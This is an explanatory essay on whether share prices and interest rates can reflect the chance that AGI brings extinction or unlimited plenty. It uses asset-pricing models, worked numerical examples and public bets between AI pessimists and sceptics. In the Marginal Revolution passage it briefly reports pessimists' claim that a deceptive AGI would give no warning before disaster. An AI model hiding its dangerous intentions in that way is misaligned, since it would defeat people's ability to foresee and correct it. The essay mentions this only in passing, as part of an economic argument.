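# Can the Stock Market Price a Technology That Would End the Economy It Trades In?

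## The objection and how a share gets its price

Forecasters look to share and bond prices for hints about coming events because these prices combine the opinions of many people who lose money when they are wrong. One such event is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. AGI is hard to price because it might end the economy in which shares and bonds have value, either by killing everyone or by making everything so plentiful that nobody needs a dividend.

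Transformative AI is a wider term for any AI that changes economic growth or human survival on a scale without modern precedent. AGI that spread slowly through offices might not qualify, and a narrower system might. Early online discussions mostly used an older term, the singularity, for a time when machines surpass human intelligence and the world changes too much for anyone today to foresee.

### A question on LessWrong

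In 2020, as the coronavirus pushed share prices down, John Maxwell asked readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people expect powerful AI, why believers in the singularity were not betting on it. Maxwell was buying shares in companies that seemed to have a real chance of building AGI, including Facebook and Uber, and thought the market was ignoring that chance. *We need a standard set of community advice* (2021), a post about preparing one's finances for AGI, credited Maxwell and made a similar case. Its author had put about $10,000 into Google, Microsoft and Facebook, in proportion to the number of papers each had published at two large machine-learning conferences.

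Maxwell expected some readers to object that money will be worthless after the singularity, and gave reasons for owning the shares anyway. Their price might rise sharply before then, and the owner could sell them, quit work and spend the proceeds on making AI safe. Shareholders also have some say in what a company does, and wealth might still matter a lot if the world after the singularity were very unequal.

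One commenter asked why the shares would ever soar, arguing that "stock markets can't price in their own non-existence." Anyone who believes in the singularity will want to sell the shares, the commenter wrote, and those who don't believe in it have little reason to buy.

Maxwell answered both parts of the objection. The average investor is not an altruist, Maxwell argued, and will hold the shares in the hope of being rich or powerful after the singularity. Maxwell asked sceptics to imagine a company whose robots can take over most manual labour, but only after a person-year of work to automate each job. That company would become enormously valuable while the world still looked familiar, and an investor who thought the singularity was nonsense would buy its shares for the profits.

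The commenter argues that a payoff that arrives after AGI is worth nothing to whoever receives it, so people who expect AGI sell the shares that would gain from it. People who don't expect AGI may buy those shares, but for other reasons. The commenter concludes that nobody on either side of a trade is paying for the chance of AGI, so the price cannot reflect it.

The claim about worthless money is not enough to establish the commenter's conclusion. A share that will be worthless in ten years may still be worth holding for two, if somebody will pay more for it then. And if believers sell in large numbers, their selling lowers the price, so the price reflects their belief. Neither point refutes the commenter, since the first depends on finding a later buyer and the believers may be too few to affect the price.

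*What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?* observes that share prices do not seem to allow for machine superintelligence in the near future. It concludes that either the market is making a mistake or its prices are strong evidence that superintelligence is not coming soon. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, posed a similar choice using interest rates. If the objection is right and prices cannot reflect AGI at all, neither choice applies, because the lack of a market reaction is not evidence either way. One reader likened buying shares for a world after superintelligence to picking the companies that would gain most from news of an asteroid about to shatter the Earth. The same reader wondered whether American share prices had ever allowed for a Soviet conquest.

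### What a share is worth

A share is a legal claim to a small part of a company. Its owner receives part of what the company pays out, usually as a yearly dividend, and can sell the share to someone else. *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, the opening chapter of Cochrane's textbook on asset pricing, defines the payoff from holding a share for one period as next period's price plus the dividend.

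This year's price depends on next year's, which in turn depends on the following year's dividend and price. Repeating this step indefinitely makes today's price equal to the discounted value of all future dividends. This assumes there is no bubble, meaning that the present value of a resale shrinks to zero as the resale date moves further into the future. So even a trader who means to sell within a week is relying on dividends many years away, through a chain of later buyers.

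The value today of a possible $100 payoff next year depends on how likely the payoff is and how useful a dollar will be to the buyer by then. Economists call the value to a person of one more unit of consumption its marginal utility, and it falls as the person gets richer. *Financial Markets and the Real Economy*, a handbook chapter, describes it as a kind of hunger, or how much happier you would be if you found a dollar in the street.

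Risk aversion, written γ (gamma), measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a person consumes more. In the standard formula, that value, called marginal utility, equals consumption to the power −γ. If γ is 1, a person who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. If γ is 2, the extra dollar is worth a quarter as much, and a person whose consumption has risen a hundredfold values it one ten-thousandth as much as before. The formula makes the commenter's claim about plenty precise, with the value of an extra dollar never reaching zero but potentially coming close.

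Cochrane derives the price from an investor's choice about whether to buy slightly more of an asset. Buying means consuming less today, and the sacrifice equals the price times today's marginal utility. The gain is the payoff times marginal utility at the later date, averaged over everything that might happen and reduced a little for impatience. An investor who finds the gain larger than the sacrifice buys more, and one who finds it smaller sells. Trading stops when they are equal:

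price × marginal utility now = expected value of (β × marginal utility later × payoff)

Here β (beta) is a number slightly below 1 that stands for impatience. Dividing both sides by marginal utility now gives the basic pricing equation:

p = E(m x)

Here p is the price, x is the payoff, and E is an average weighted by probability. The term m, which economists call the stochastic discount factor, is β times marginal utility later divided by marginal utility now. It is the weight the market puts on a dollar at a given date and in a given state of the world, where a state is one complete way things might turn out.

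*Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, derives the same equation by assuming only that no trade yields a risk-free profit. It follows that one set of weights can price every asset, but that set is unique only if markets are complete, with as many independent assets as there are states. Nobody trades an asset that pays out after human extinction, so prices alone may not reveal what weight, if any, investors give to a dollar in that state.

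As a simple example of the equation, suppose next year will be either ordinary or an AI boom in which everyone consumes twice as much as now. Suppose also that γ is 2 and that the share pays four times as much in the boom as in an ordinary year. The example ignores impatience.

| | Ordinary year | AI boom |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 90% | 10% |
| Consumption compared with now | 1 | 2 |
| Weight on a dollar (m) | 1 | 1/4 |
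| Payoff of the share | $100 | $400 |
| Contribution to today's price | $90 | $10 |

The price is $100, although the average payoff is $130. Investors pay less than the average because the share pays the most when they need the money least. Insurance is the opposite case, as Cochrane notes. A fire policy pays out when the owner has lost a house, so people pay more for it than they expect to get back.

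The same weights determine the real interest rate, the return on safe lending after inflation. A bond that pays $1 in either state costs 90 cents for the ordinary year plus 2.5 cents for the boom, or 92.5 cents, so it returns about 8%. With no chance of a boom, it would cost $1 and return 0%. People who expect to be richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. This is why Chow and colleagues looked at interest rates for signs of AGI. They argued that expecting either aligned AI, which does what people want, or unaligned AI, which might kill them, should raise real interest rates.

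The commenter's claim that payoffs after AGI are worthless amounts to replacing the 1/4 in the table with a zero. Each dollar paid out in the boom then has zero weight, so the share costs $90 however large the company's profits in the boom might be.

### When news is in the price

Traders call news "priced in" when the price already reflects it, so that trading on it brings no extra gain on average. The efficient-market hypothesis is the claim that prices reflect the available information. In a 1970 survey, the economist Eugene Fama distinguished three versions of it. In the weak version, nobody can systematically beat the market by studying past prices. The semi-strong version extends this to all public information, and the strong version to private information as well. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences considers the strong version unrealistic on its face. Under any of the three, investors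 in an efficient market can all be badly wrong about AGI, provided that nobody could have known better from the information that version covers.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from event studies, which track a share's price in the days around an announcement. One study looked at 88 American companies that announced they would start paying dividends. Their shares rose by about 5% around the day of the announcement, after allowing for the movement of the whole market, and showed no unusual movement in the weeks before or after. The evidence is weaker over longer periods. Robert Shiller found that share prices swing far more than the dividends that follow can justify, at least if investors discount the future at a constant rate. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2013* (2013) that nobody can predict prices over the next few days or weeks,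 but that it is quite possible to foresee their broad course over three to five years. AGI has no announcement date and investors have to judge it over years, so the weaker long-term evidence is the kind that applies to it.

Maxwell had tried a rough event study. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's parent company Alphabet, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and Maxwell saw no sign of the win in a chart of Alphabet's share price. Maxwell took this as a hint that investors were ignoring progress in AI. Another reader pointed out that AlphaGo had already beaten the professional player Fan Hui, which the company had announced months earlier, so traders had less to learn from the Lee match than the headlines suggested.

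Fama raised a more basic problem in his survey. Judging whether a price reflects some piece of information requires knowing what the right price would be, which requires a theory of the weights. Any test of the market is therefore also a test of the theory. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem, and the share in the table is a severe example. If the chance of a boom rises from 10% to 50%, the two states contribute $50 each and the price is still $100. The payoff in the boom is four times as large, but each dollar counts a quarter as much, so the two effects cancel exactly. The exact match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but the effects can partly cancel with other numbers too. Alphabet's investors could therefore have raised their estimate of the chance of AGI considerably in March 2016 without much effect on the share price. The change would have shown up in the price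 of the bond, which falls from 92.5 to 62.5 cents in the example.

### Four meanings of "impossible"

Call a state an end state if asset holdings no longer affect anyone's welfare in it, whether through extinction or through unlimited plenty. Someone who says that a market cannot price AGI may mean any of the following:

- The price leaves out the end states.
- The price carries no information about the end states.
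- Nobody can profit from being right about them.
- No finite price exists.

Each needs its own test, because one can hold while another fails. The table shows that a price can leave something out and still carry information about it. If a dollar has zero weight in the boom, the price leaves the boom out, but it is $90 when the chance of a boom is 10% and $50 when the chance is 50%. An observer who knew the other numbers could work out the chance from the price. With a weight of 1/4, the price includes the boom, but the observer can't learn from it how likely the boom is. The price of an annuity, which pays a retired person an income for life, also leaves out the end. The buyer pays nothing for the years after death, but an eighty-year-old gets the same yearly income for less than a sixty-year-old because the seller has taken the likely date of death into account. A model with an uncertain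 end date applies the same reasoning to a whole market.

*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, a reply to Chow and colleagues, holds that a bet on early AGI only ties up money until it loses its value to the investor, who will be either dead or too rich to care. A shrewd investor who expects early AGI would spend more now instead. If that is right, well-informed traders have nothing to gain by trading on what they know, so their knowledge doesn't enter prices in the usual way.

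Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) disputes this for people who expect catastrophe. It argues that signs of trouble should appear before the end, and that a believer can profit from them by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back after the price falls. Many of the pessimists at a conference in Berkeley answered that a deceptive AGI would give no warning. Marginal Revolution replied that this amounts to predicting that neither events nor their own arguments will ever persuade the investors who set prices. The reply is a problem for anyone who thinks the public case for doom is strong and getting stronger. It has less force against someone who expects the decisive evidence to stay inside one laboratory until the last week.

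Optimists about share prices can make a similar argument. A commenter on *We need a standard set of community advice* thought money would be practically worthless after AGI but that preparing was still worthwhile, because the gains might arrive early enough to pay for last-minute safety work. A professional investor in the same discussion wrote that anyone who expects AGI more than ten years from now should ignore it when choosing shares, because markets do not price in events that far ahead and other factors will determine returns until then.

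If nobody can find a way to profit from believing in AGI, share prices may leave out AGI or may already account for it. In an efficient market, nobody can expect to profit from public information because prices already reflect it.

The claim that no finite price exists rests on payoffs growing too fast, not on their being worthless. If dividends grow at a steady rate forever, a share's price equals next year's dividend divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. A share about to pay $5, with a discount rate of 7% and growth of 2%, costs $100. With growth of 6% it costs $500, and with growth of 7% its discounted dividends add up to infinity.

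## How the chance of an end enters prices

The model in *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) treats human extinction ("doom") and the end of material scarcity ("bliss") alike, assuming that asset holdings stop mattering to anyone once either arrives. After extinction, nobody would be left to spend the money from a government bond, and in a world of unlimited plenty the bond's owner would have no use for it.

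### A last date that nobody knows

Economists usually describe an investor as someone who adds up the utility of consumption in every future year, counting later years slightly less because of impatience. In Andrews and Farboodi's model the adding up stops at an uncertain end date, T. The investor tries to maximise the expected value of

β u(C₁) + β² u(C₂) + … + β^T u(C_T)

Here C is consumption in a given year, u is the utility it brings, and β stands for impatience, as in Cochrane's equation.

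Life may go on after T, and under bliss it would be very good. Andrews and Farboodi allow for this by giving each person some level of utility after T that does not depend on the assets they hold. Because this utility is the same whatever an investor buys, it affects neither the investor's choices nor prices. Andrews and Farboodi therefore set it to zero, which doesn't imply that bliss is no better than death.

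Cochrane's reasoning about an investor who might buy slightly more of an asset still applies, except that the investor enjoys a payoff due in h years only if T has not passed by then. The price of a claim that pays x in h years is therefore p = E(m x) again, with a new factor in m:

m = β^h × (marginal utility in h years ÷ marginal utility now) × 1{h ≤ T}

The last factor works like a switch. It equals 1 if the payoff arrives no later than T, and 0 if it arrives afterwards. Futures in which the switch is off contribute nothing to the average, so the price becomes

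p = (chance that T has not passed in h years) × (average of ordinary m × x over the futures in which T has not passed)

where "ordinary m" is the discount factor without the switch.

This formula does not include what the claim pays after T. A company could promise to double its dividends after T, or to cancel them, and its share price would not move. The chance that T comes before the payment is due lowers the price by reducing the first factor. If investors come to believe that there is a one-in-three chance of an end within ten years, and their other beliefs stay the same, a claim due in ten years sells for two-thirds of its former price, while a claim due next week sells for almost the same as before.

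### From the hazard rate to the interest rate

To get an interest rate from the model, we need to assume something about how T arrives. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate, λ (lambda), which is the yearly probability that the end arrives, given that it has not yet come. The chance of getting through h years is then e^(−λh), where e is the constant 2.718… that appears in formulas for steady growth and decay. Impatience at a yearly rate ρ (rho) multiplies the value of the payoff by e^(−ρh). If consumption grows at a steady rate g, marginal utility falls at the rate γg, which multiplies the value by e^(−γgh). A safe bond that pays $1 in h years therefore costs

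e^(−ρh) × e^(−γgh) × e^(−λh) = e^(−(ρ + γg + λ)h)

and the real interest rate on it is

r = ρ + γg + λ

The version without a separate hazard is called the Ramsey rule. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish based their January 2023 argument about AGI on it and included the probability of death in ρ. They wrote that people who expect humanity to be extinct next year have as little reason to save as people who expect to be rich, because nobody will be around to use the savings. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, they calculated that a rise in growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), they later derived the same effects from a household's choice between spending now and later, given a probability that the household survives.

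The hazard rate has exactly the same effect on r as impatience. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives some of the history. In Olivier Blanchard's 1985 model, people discount the future at a steady rate even if their only reason is the chance of dying, and in 2000 Graciela Chichilnisky derived the same form of discounting from a risk of extinction.

There is some evidence that people save and invest less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy. They also cite a study of Huntington's disease, which shortens life expectancy to around 60. People who learned earlier that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings are weaker evidence about extinction, because someone who expects to die young may still save for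 their children. Chow and colleagues also acknowledge that interest rates across the economy need not rise when some individuals save less.

Suppose impatience is 2% a year, γ is 2 and consumption grows by 2% a year. With no hazard, the safe rate is 2% + 2 × 2% = 6%. By the earlier formula for steadily growing dividends, a share whose dividends grow at the same rate as consumption sells for 1 ÷ (6% − 2%) = 25 times next year's dividend, so its price-dividend ratio is 25. Now add a hazard rate of 4% a year.

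| | No hazard | Hazard of 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Real interest rate | 6% | 10% |
| Price-dividend ratio of the share | 25 | 12.5 |
| Price of $1 due in 1 year | 94 cents | 90 cents |
| Price of $1 due in 10 years | 55 cents | 37 cents |
| Price of $1 due in 30 years | 17 cents | 5 cents |

The share loses half its value, although the average wait for the end is 25 years and the company's business has not changed. The loss is this large because, without the hazard, half of the share's price comes from dividends more than 17 years away, and with a 4% annual hazard there is about an even chance that the end comes before then.

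Investors in the example have only become less willing to pay for things they may not be able to use. Nobody has bet on the end or bought an asset that pays out when it comes. A market can react to the chance of an end without such bets, because buyers of other assets take that chance into account. The LessWrong commenter who argued that markets can't price in their own non-existence overlooked this.

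The hazard need not be constant, and interest rates on bonds of different lengths could show when investors think the danger starts. Suppose investors are sure nothing will happen for ten years and expect a hazard of 4% a year after that. A ten-year bond still earns 6% a year. A twenty-year bond is exposed to the hazard for half its term and earns 8%, and a thirty-year bond earns about 8.7%.

### Why the growth term is less reliable

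The equation adds the hazard to the effect of growth, but the effect of growth is easier to overturn. One reason is uncertainty. Andrews and Farboodi consider investors who do not know what long-run growth AI will bring. If their estimate of the yearly growth rate follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, and growth unrelated to AI is ignored for simplicity, the yearly return on a safe bond due in h years becomes roughly

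r = ρ + γμ + λ − ½γ²hσ²

The last term lowers the interest rate because people save more to protect themselves against slow growth. The term grows with h because a growth rate that turns out low stays low for the whole period. With γ at 2 and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, it lowers the return on a twenty-year bond by 3.6 points, which would offset most of the effect of a 4% hazard. An unremarkable twenty-year rate could therefore mean that investors aren't thinking about AI, or that they expect it to have enormous effects but have little idea what those effects will be.

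Whose consumption grows also matters. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which people differ in what they own and earn. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe rate falls to near zero and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

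*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, July 2026 version) explains how this can happen. AI may shift wealth towards people who own risky assets. If the lenders whose saving sets the price of safe bonds do not share in those gains, or if their wages fall, they may expect to consume less even while the economy as a whole consumes more. In the example above, if the lenders expect their consumption to shrink by 1% a year, the safe rate without a hazard is 2% − 2% = 0%.

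Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors weighted by wealth, so if a small elite expects to become extremely rich, its wish to spend early will largely determine the interest rate. They also doubted that the economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. Maresca's result shows that the first argument does not always hold. It works only if the people who expect to gain also have a large influence on the price of safe bonds, and that depends on who holds which assets.

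The hazard term does not have this weakness, because extinction would affect rich and poor alike. It therefore matters little who sets the price of the bond. In all the models that Chow and colleagues reviewed, including ones where people cannot insure their incomes, a higher risk of death raises real interest rates.

An ordinary disaster has the opposite effect on bond prices from extinction. Leaving aside impatience and growth, suppose there is a 4% chance that everyone's consumption halves next year while bonds keep paying. With γ at 2, a dollar in that state is worth four times as much as a dollar now, so a bond that pays $1 costs 96 + 16 = 112 cents. Its return is about −11% because people will pay extra for something that pays in bad times. If the 4% chance is of extinction instead, the bond costs 96 cents, for a return of about 4%. An investor should therefore pay more for a safe bond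 if they think AI might wreck the economy, but less if they think it might kill everyone.

### Extinction and plenty have the same price

In the model, the end affects prices only through the switch in m, and that switch depends only on when T arrives. If two sets of beliefs agree about the timing of T and about everything that happens before it, they give the same value of m in every possible future, and therefore the same price for every asset, even if they disagree about whether T brings extinction or plenty. It is therefore impossible to infer from prices in the model which of the two investors expect.

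For example, a pessimist might expect a 3% yearly hazard of extinction and a 1% hazard of bliss, while an optimist expects the reverse. Both expect a total hazard of 4%, so in the earlier example both would require 10% interest on a safe bond and value the share at 12.5 times its dividend. They have no reason to trade with each other, even though they disagree about whether extinction or bliss is more likely.

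The proof requires a dollar to be worth nothing under bliss. Andrews and Farboodi assume that marginal utility falls towards zero as consumption rises, and that consumption is unlimited under bliss. Great but finite wealth isn't enough, because a dollar would still have some small value. A bond with a fixed payoff may then be worth almost nothing, but a share's dividends might also grow enormously, which can keep them valuable.

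Some economists doubt that growth must make money less useful. Chow and colleagues discuss work by Philip Trammell showing that new goods can keep marginal utility high forever, even as consumption grows without limit. A medieval king who had every good of his time might still have paid a fortune for antibiotics. They also consider people who care only about how their consumption compares with the average. If everyone gets richer together, such people value another dollar as much as before. In either case money would stay useful amid plenty, so the prospect of extinction would still raise interest rates, but the prospect of plenty would not.

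The years before extinction may also differ from the years before plenty. If plenty follows ten years of booming consumption and extinction follows ten ordinary years, the two beliefs differ about what happens before T, so the proof does not apply. An observer might then find signs of the boom in prices, but still could not learn from them what happens at T itself.

### Free claims on a world without money

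A zero weight conflicts with the standard assumption in finance that there are no arbitrages. An arbitrage is a trade that costs nothing, can never lose money and has some chance of making money. Textbooks assume that no such trades exist because everyone would want an unlimited amount of them. Under this assumption, m must be greater than zero in every state that has some chance of happening.

A claim that pays $100 after T and nothing before has a price of zero if m is zero after T. It can never lose money and it may pay $100, so by the textbook definition it is an arbitrage. But nobody rushes to buy it, because under extinction nobody will receive the $100 and under bliss nobody will want it. The usual argument that investors would buy it assumes that more money is always better than less, which is false after T.

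Andrews and Farboodi's July 2026 version therefore replaces the usual condition, m > 0, with the weaker condition m ≥ 0. A claim that pays only in end states can then have a price of zero, but a claim whose payoff is never negative still can't have a negative price. Before T the usual rule still applies, so a claim that might pay $1 in some state where people still want money must have a positive price, however unlikely that state is.

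### Why relative prices do not reveal the end

With the weaker condition in place, Andrews and Farboodi prove a result about pairs of claims. Take two claims, Y and Z, that each make a single payment on the same date. The ratio of their prices is

E(m Y) ÷ E(m Z)

Each average covers futures where m is positive and futures where m is zero. The futures where m is zero add nothing, so each average equals the probability that m is positive times the average over only those futures. This probability appears in both the top and the bottom of the ratio, and it cancels:

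price of Y ÷ price of Z = E(m Y, given m > 0) ÷ E(m Z, given m > 0)

The right-hand side depends only on what investors expect if people still have a use for money on that date, so it doesn't contain the probability of an end. The proof doesn't require complete markets or any particular formula for utility.

In the earlier example of an AI boom, a dollar in the boom has a weight of 1/4, and the share pays $100 in ordinary times and $400 in the boom. Here the bond pays $100 in both. The table adds a 20% chance of an end before the payment date, first by reducing the probabilities of ordinary times and the boom in equal proportion. In the last column, an end instead replaces half of the boom's probability.

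| | No end | End equally likely to replace either state | End replaces half the boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 90% | 72% | 90% |
| AI boom | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| End | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| Price of the bond | $92.50 | $74.00 | $91.25 |
| Price of the share | $100.00 | $80.00 | $95.00 |
| Share price ÷ bond price | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.04 |

When the chance of an end reduces each state's probability by a fifth, both prices fall by a fifth and their ratio stays at 1.08. Someone who knew only the ratio could not tell whether investors gave the end no chance or a 20% chance.

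In the last column the ratio falls to 1.04, although the chance of an end is only 5%. This does not contradict the proof, because the ratio falls only because a boom has become less likely among the futures where money still matters. The 5% comes entirely out of the probability of a boom, and the probability of ordinary times is unchanged.

*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) contains a model of this kind, in which a singularity may either kill everyone or make AI companies' dividends grow faster than those of other companies. Raising the probability of extinction makes the futures in which AI shares do better less likely, so it narrows the gap between the valuations of AI shares and other shares. This is probably the more realistic case, since most people who fear extinction from AI think it would come from the same technology that might otherwise cause a boom. A change in the relative price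 of AI shares might therefore come from a change in beliefs about extinction, but we could not tell this from the relative price alone, since investors might instead have become less hopeful about AI profits.

The proof also requires the claims to pay on the same date, which ordinary shares do not. At the 6% interest rate from the earlier example, a company whose dividends never grow sells for 16.7 times its dividend, and one whose dividends grow by 4% a year sells for 50 times. A 4% hazard cuts these ratios to 10 and 16.7. The company with flat dividends loses 40% of its value, and the growing company loses 67% because more of its value comes from distant dividends. Comparing the prices of two companies can therefore give a hint about the chance of an end, but only because it compares nearer payments with more distant ones.

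The same cancellation affects the risk-neutral probabilities that traders work out from option prices. Each one is the chance of a state multiplied by that state's weight m, then rescaled so that they all add up to 100%. An end state has a weight of zero, so its risk-neutral probability is zero however likely it is. In the first two columns of the table, ordinary times have a risk-neutral probability of about 97% and the boom about 3%. Anyone who mistook these numbers for forecasts would conclude that investors thought the end impossible, even in the column where they give it a 20% chance.

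### Reading the level of prices

An observer who wants to know the chance of an end has to look at how expensive future payments are in general, but other changes can affect that too. The table below makes one change at a time to the earlier example. The last row assumes that a government might confiscate the company's shares while people's consumption is unchanged.

| Change | Real interest rate | Price-dividend ratio |
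|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 25 |
| A 4% yearly hazard of an end | 10% | 12.5 |
| Growth rises from 2% to 6% | 14% | 12.5 |
| A 4% yearly chance that the shares are lost to confiscation | 6% | 12.5 |

Share prices alone cannot distinguish the last three rows, since the ratio halves in each, but the safe interest rate can. With γ at 2, faster growth lowers the ratio because the rise in the interest rate outweighs the rise in dividends. Confiscation makes one company's payments less likely without making money less useful, so it leaves the safe rate at 6%. An end makes all later payments useless, so it raises the safe rate by the size of the hazard.

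An observer who has both numbers still can't work out the hazard without knowing how impatient investors are. In the row with an end, someone who believed that impatience was 6% instead of 2% would conclude that there was no hazard. Bond prices on a single day can't settle this, because impatience and the hazard enter the equation as a sum. Changes over time are easier to interpret, because people are unlikely to become much more impatient within a few weeks. If safe rates jump just after news about AI, impatience is a poor explanation. Andrews and Farboodi use this idea to study bond yields around the release of new AI models, and they use the ratio of two bonds' prices to check whether a change in the chance of an end could be the whole explanation.

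In this model, payoffs in the end states therefore add nothing to the price of any asset. Prices still carry information about the end states, because the probability of those states affects the general level of prices, and interest rates most clearly. That probability cancels out of the relative price of claims that pay on the same date.

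## Whether someone who expects AGI should sell

In Andrews and Farboodi's model, money stops mattering to everyone on the same date. But not everyone who expects AGI expects money to stop mattering to them. Some think AGI would make them rich, some think they would lose their jobs, and some plan to give their money away. Whether they should sell a share that would gain from AGI depends on which of these applies to them and on what they do with the proceeds.

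### Three owners of one share

Suppose a share makes a single payment next year, of $100 if AGI has come and $1 if it has not. Everyone agrees that the chance of AGI is 10%, so the expected payoff is 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1 = $10.90. Leave out impatience, and assume that without AGI people will consume the same amount as now, so that a dollar in that case has a weight of 1. By Cochrane's equation, the most a person should pay for the share is

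value = 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × (weight on a dollar under AGI) × $100

The first owner has a γ of 2 and expects to consume 50 times as much if AGI comes. A dollar would then be worth 1/2,500 as much to this owner as it is now, so the $100 payoff adds less than half a cent to the share's value, which is about 90 cents.

The second owner gives everything to charity and thinks each further dollar does as much good as the last. A dollar under AGI therefore keeps a weight of 1, and the share is worth $10.90 to this owner.

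The third owner has a γ of 2, like the first, but expects to lose work to AI and consume a quarter less. A dollar under AGI is then worth (3/4)^−2, or about 1.78, times as much to this owner as a dollar now, which makes the share worth about $18.70. This owner values the share as insurance against being made poorer by AI.

The table also shows the results if the chance of AGI is 50%, and if it is 10% but AGI would have a 50% chance of killing everyone.

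| Owner | Weight on a dollar if AGI comes and people survive | 10% chance of AGI | 50% chance of AGI | 10% chance, half of it extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times richer | 1/2,500 | $0.90 | $0.52 | $0.90 |
| Gives to charity | 1 | $10.90 | $50.50 | $5.90 |
| A quarter poorer | 1.78 | $18.68 | $89.39 | $9.79 |

If the share costs $10 and the chance of AGI is 10%, the first owner should sell and the other two should buy, even though all three agree on that chance. If it rises to 50%, the first owner has more reason to sell and the others have more reason to buy. The LessWrong commenter who expected believers to sell was right only about people like the first owner. In the last column, which accounts for fear of extinction, all three should sell at $10.

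These values apply to a small purchase. If the third owner normally consumes $100 a year and expects $75 under AGI, a quarter of a share would make up the loss. If we ignore the price of that quarter, further shares would be worth only $10.90 each to this owner.

### What the seller does with the money

A seller has to put the proceeds somewhere, and if AGI ended the economy, cash and government bonds would become useless along with the share. Suppose the first owner sells the share for $10 and buys safe bonds that pay back $10 next year. If AGI does not come, the owner has $10 instead of $1. If it does come, the owner has $10 instead of $100, but is by then so rich that the missing $90 matters little.

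Selling the share to buy bonds helps only if AGI doesn't arrive, so it makes sense for someone who has doubts about AGI. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive before the bonds pay would be swapping $100 for $10 in the only future they expect. They gain from selling only if they spend the money before AGI arrives.

The same reasoning can justify borrowing. Chow and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and whose income will otherwise stay the same. At zero interest, this person would expect to repay only $5 of a $10 loan, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be left to repay it. They would want to borrow until the interest rate reached 100%. Because the borrower gets the money at the start, the plan works even if other investors never come to share the belief. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists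 with such beliefs could borrow to pay for work on AI safety.

Caplan, an economist who dismisses the danger of extinction from AI, wrote in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years. He thinks people who took their own pessimism seriously would obviously do so. But a pessimist gains little by spending early unless they are very confident of extinction. Suppose someone with a γ of 1 has $5 million to spend over 50 years, at an interest rate of zero. With no danger of extinction, they would do best to spend $100,000 a year.

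| Chance that the world ends in five years | Best yearly spending in the first five years | Best yearly spending afterwards | Gain, as extra spending in every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $182,000 | $91,000 | 3% |
| 95% | $690,000 | $34,000 | 172% |

For someone who thinks the end is 50% likely, the best plan is only as good as having 3% more to spend each year, and the interest on an actual loan could easily cancel that gain. Someone who thinks the end is 95% likely has much more to gain, and Caplan's criticism of that person is fair.

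It is also hard to borrow a lot, because lenders want collateral and regular repayments. Some people who expect AGI use ordinary loans. One participant in the debate over interest rates reported knowing many investors who expected transformative AI soon and were more attracted than other people to cheap 30-year mortgages.

A believer can also bet that interest rates will rise. When they do, existing bonds lose value, and long-term bonds lose the most. Chow and colleagues calculate that a rise of 3 percentage points would cut the value of a fund of long-term inflation-protected US government bonds by about 60%. Anyone who had sold the fund short would profit, and could spend the profit if the rise came early enough. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written publicly about betting against 30-year government bonds in this way.

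This bet can fail even if AGI comes when the investor expects it. Rates may fall first and force the investor to give up, or everyone may die before other investors change their minds. Chow and colleagues reply that the second failure requires both a very sudden catastrophe and investors who are slow to see it coming. *Bets on an Extreme Future* recommends a similar bet for estimating the chance of extreme events. People would bet on how others will bet closer to the event, when they will presumably know more about it.

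### Bets that pay the pessimist first

An ordinary bet on extinction is useless to the pessimist, who can never collect. The bet works better when the sceptic pays at the start and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives. Caplan (2017) made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned that it could kill everyone. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if uncontrolled AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world counts as ended only if no biological humans remain on the surface of the Earth.

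Caplan regards this mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030. In a comment, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Financially, it hardly differs. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed the $100 elsewhere at less than 5.5% after inflation, that loan would have been cheaper for him no matter how likely the end of the world was.

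The bet is a poor guide to what Yudkowsky believed, since he wrote that it did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the date. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he joked that he was exploiting Caplan's luck to save the world.

Greg Colbourn has since accepted worse terms twice. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, by Vasco Grilo, quotes Colbourn as saying that AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. Grilo paid Colbourn €10,000 in 2024 and is due to receive €20,000 in early 2028 if humanity survives, a return of about 21% a year. In 2026 Caplan paid Colbourn $250 in exchange for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the start of 2030. Doubling his money in less than four years would give Caplan a return of at least 19% a year.

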